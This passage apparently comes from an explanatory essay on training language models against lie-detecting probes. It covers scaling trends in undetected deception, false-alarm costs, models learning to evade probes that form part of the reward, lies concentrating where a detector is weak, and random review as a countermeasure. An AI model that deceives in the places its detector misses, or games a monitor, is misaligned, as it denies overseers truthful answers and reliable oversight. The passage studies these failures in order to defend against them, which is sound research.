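The same group's later paper, *Scaling Trends*, extends the method to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The paper kept the distance from the reference model roughly constant across model sizes, so that training could change each model by a similar amount. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

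Larger models could have done worse, because at lower detection rates their reward models were better at giving high scores to missed lies. But their reference models lied less to begin with, and the researchers think this made up for it. That fits the formula above, in which an answer's final weight depends on how common it was at the start.

False alarms turned out to be a larger practical problem. When the researchers trained a probe on answers written by other models and applied it to those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high detection rates. Such flags waste the expensive reviewers' time. To avoid that cost, the researchers also tried treating every flagged answer as a lie, so that a flagged truth earned −1 too. Honesty then pays on average if

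*q* ≥ (1 + 2*r*)/3.

By this formula, a detection rate of 67% is enough even when the false-alarm rate is 50%. Cundy and Gleave's preliminary results showed deception rising again when false alarms became common, but the later experiments did not.

Both papers use the probe only to label examples. When the probe's score is part of the reward, models can learn to exploit its mistakes more directly. *Scaling Trends* cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models trained this way learned to evade the probe unless the penalty for moving away from the reference model or the weight on the probe's score was large enough.

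In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had more success with probes that assessed whether a model had properly corrected its own doubtful claims. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't alter. The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer mistakes. The rest came from corrections the system prompted while the model was in use. Hallucinations are also mostly mistakes rather than lies, so the model may have had no knowledge to conceal.

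Developers can also update a detector after training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025), retraining the probes on the changed model restored their accuracy, although these probes detected toxic language, not lies. Cundy and Gleave found that many lies by the GRPO model in the first row of their results still had higher probe scores than honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but caused more false alarms.

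### Which results hold when the detection rate changes

Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that an unflagged statement is true only if it uses the current model's detection rate. Suppose a model sells cars, a third of which are good, and calls all of them "good". A buyer who detected 70% of the model's lies before training will think that an unflagged car has a 63% chance of being good. If training has since reduced the detection rate to zero, the true chance is 33%, and the buyer will lose money.

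The honesty condition also holds, provided it applies to every lie the model might tell and not just to the average lie. The dealer who faced a detector that was weak on small exaggerations chose small exaggerations, and training can lead a model to such gaps without anyone planning it. The trade-off between detection and punishment no longer holds. With a fixed detection rate, a large enough penalty makes up for a detector that misses most lies, but changing the reward for a caught lie from −1 to −100 does not discourage a lie that the probe always misses.

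Balbuzanov's result on full disclosure fails for a similar reason. It assumes that lying is a gamble the doctor dislikes, but a sender who can predict whether the detector will catch a lie isn't gambling.

Cundy and Gleave's finding that better detection reduced lying does not contradict Min and Ederer's prediction that it increases lying, because the prediction is for senders who lose nothing by getting caught, and these models lost reward. The simulated reviewers also kept preferring uncaught lies however common they became, while Min and Ederer's buyer would have stopped believing them. A proper test of the prediction would remove the penalty for getting caught and train the model against a receiver who learns how often it lies.

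A developer can restore a fixed detection rate by choosing answers for expensive review at random. If reviewers recognise every lie and see 40% of all answers, each lie has a 40% chance of exposure, however a probe scores it. A lie then earns 0.8 on average, less than the truth. In Cundy and Gleave's data, where half of the answers are lies, this would take about as many reviews as checking every answer flagged by a probe that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers. If only 2% of answers were lies, the probe would flag fewer than 3% of answers for review, while random review would still have to cover more than a third.
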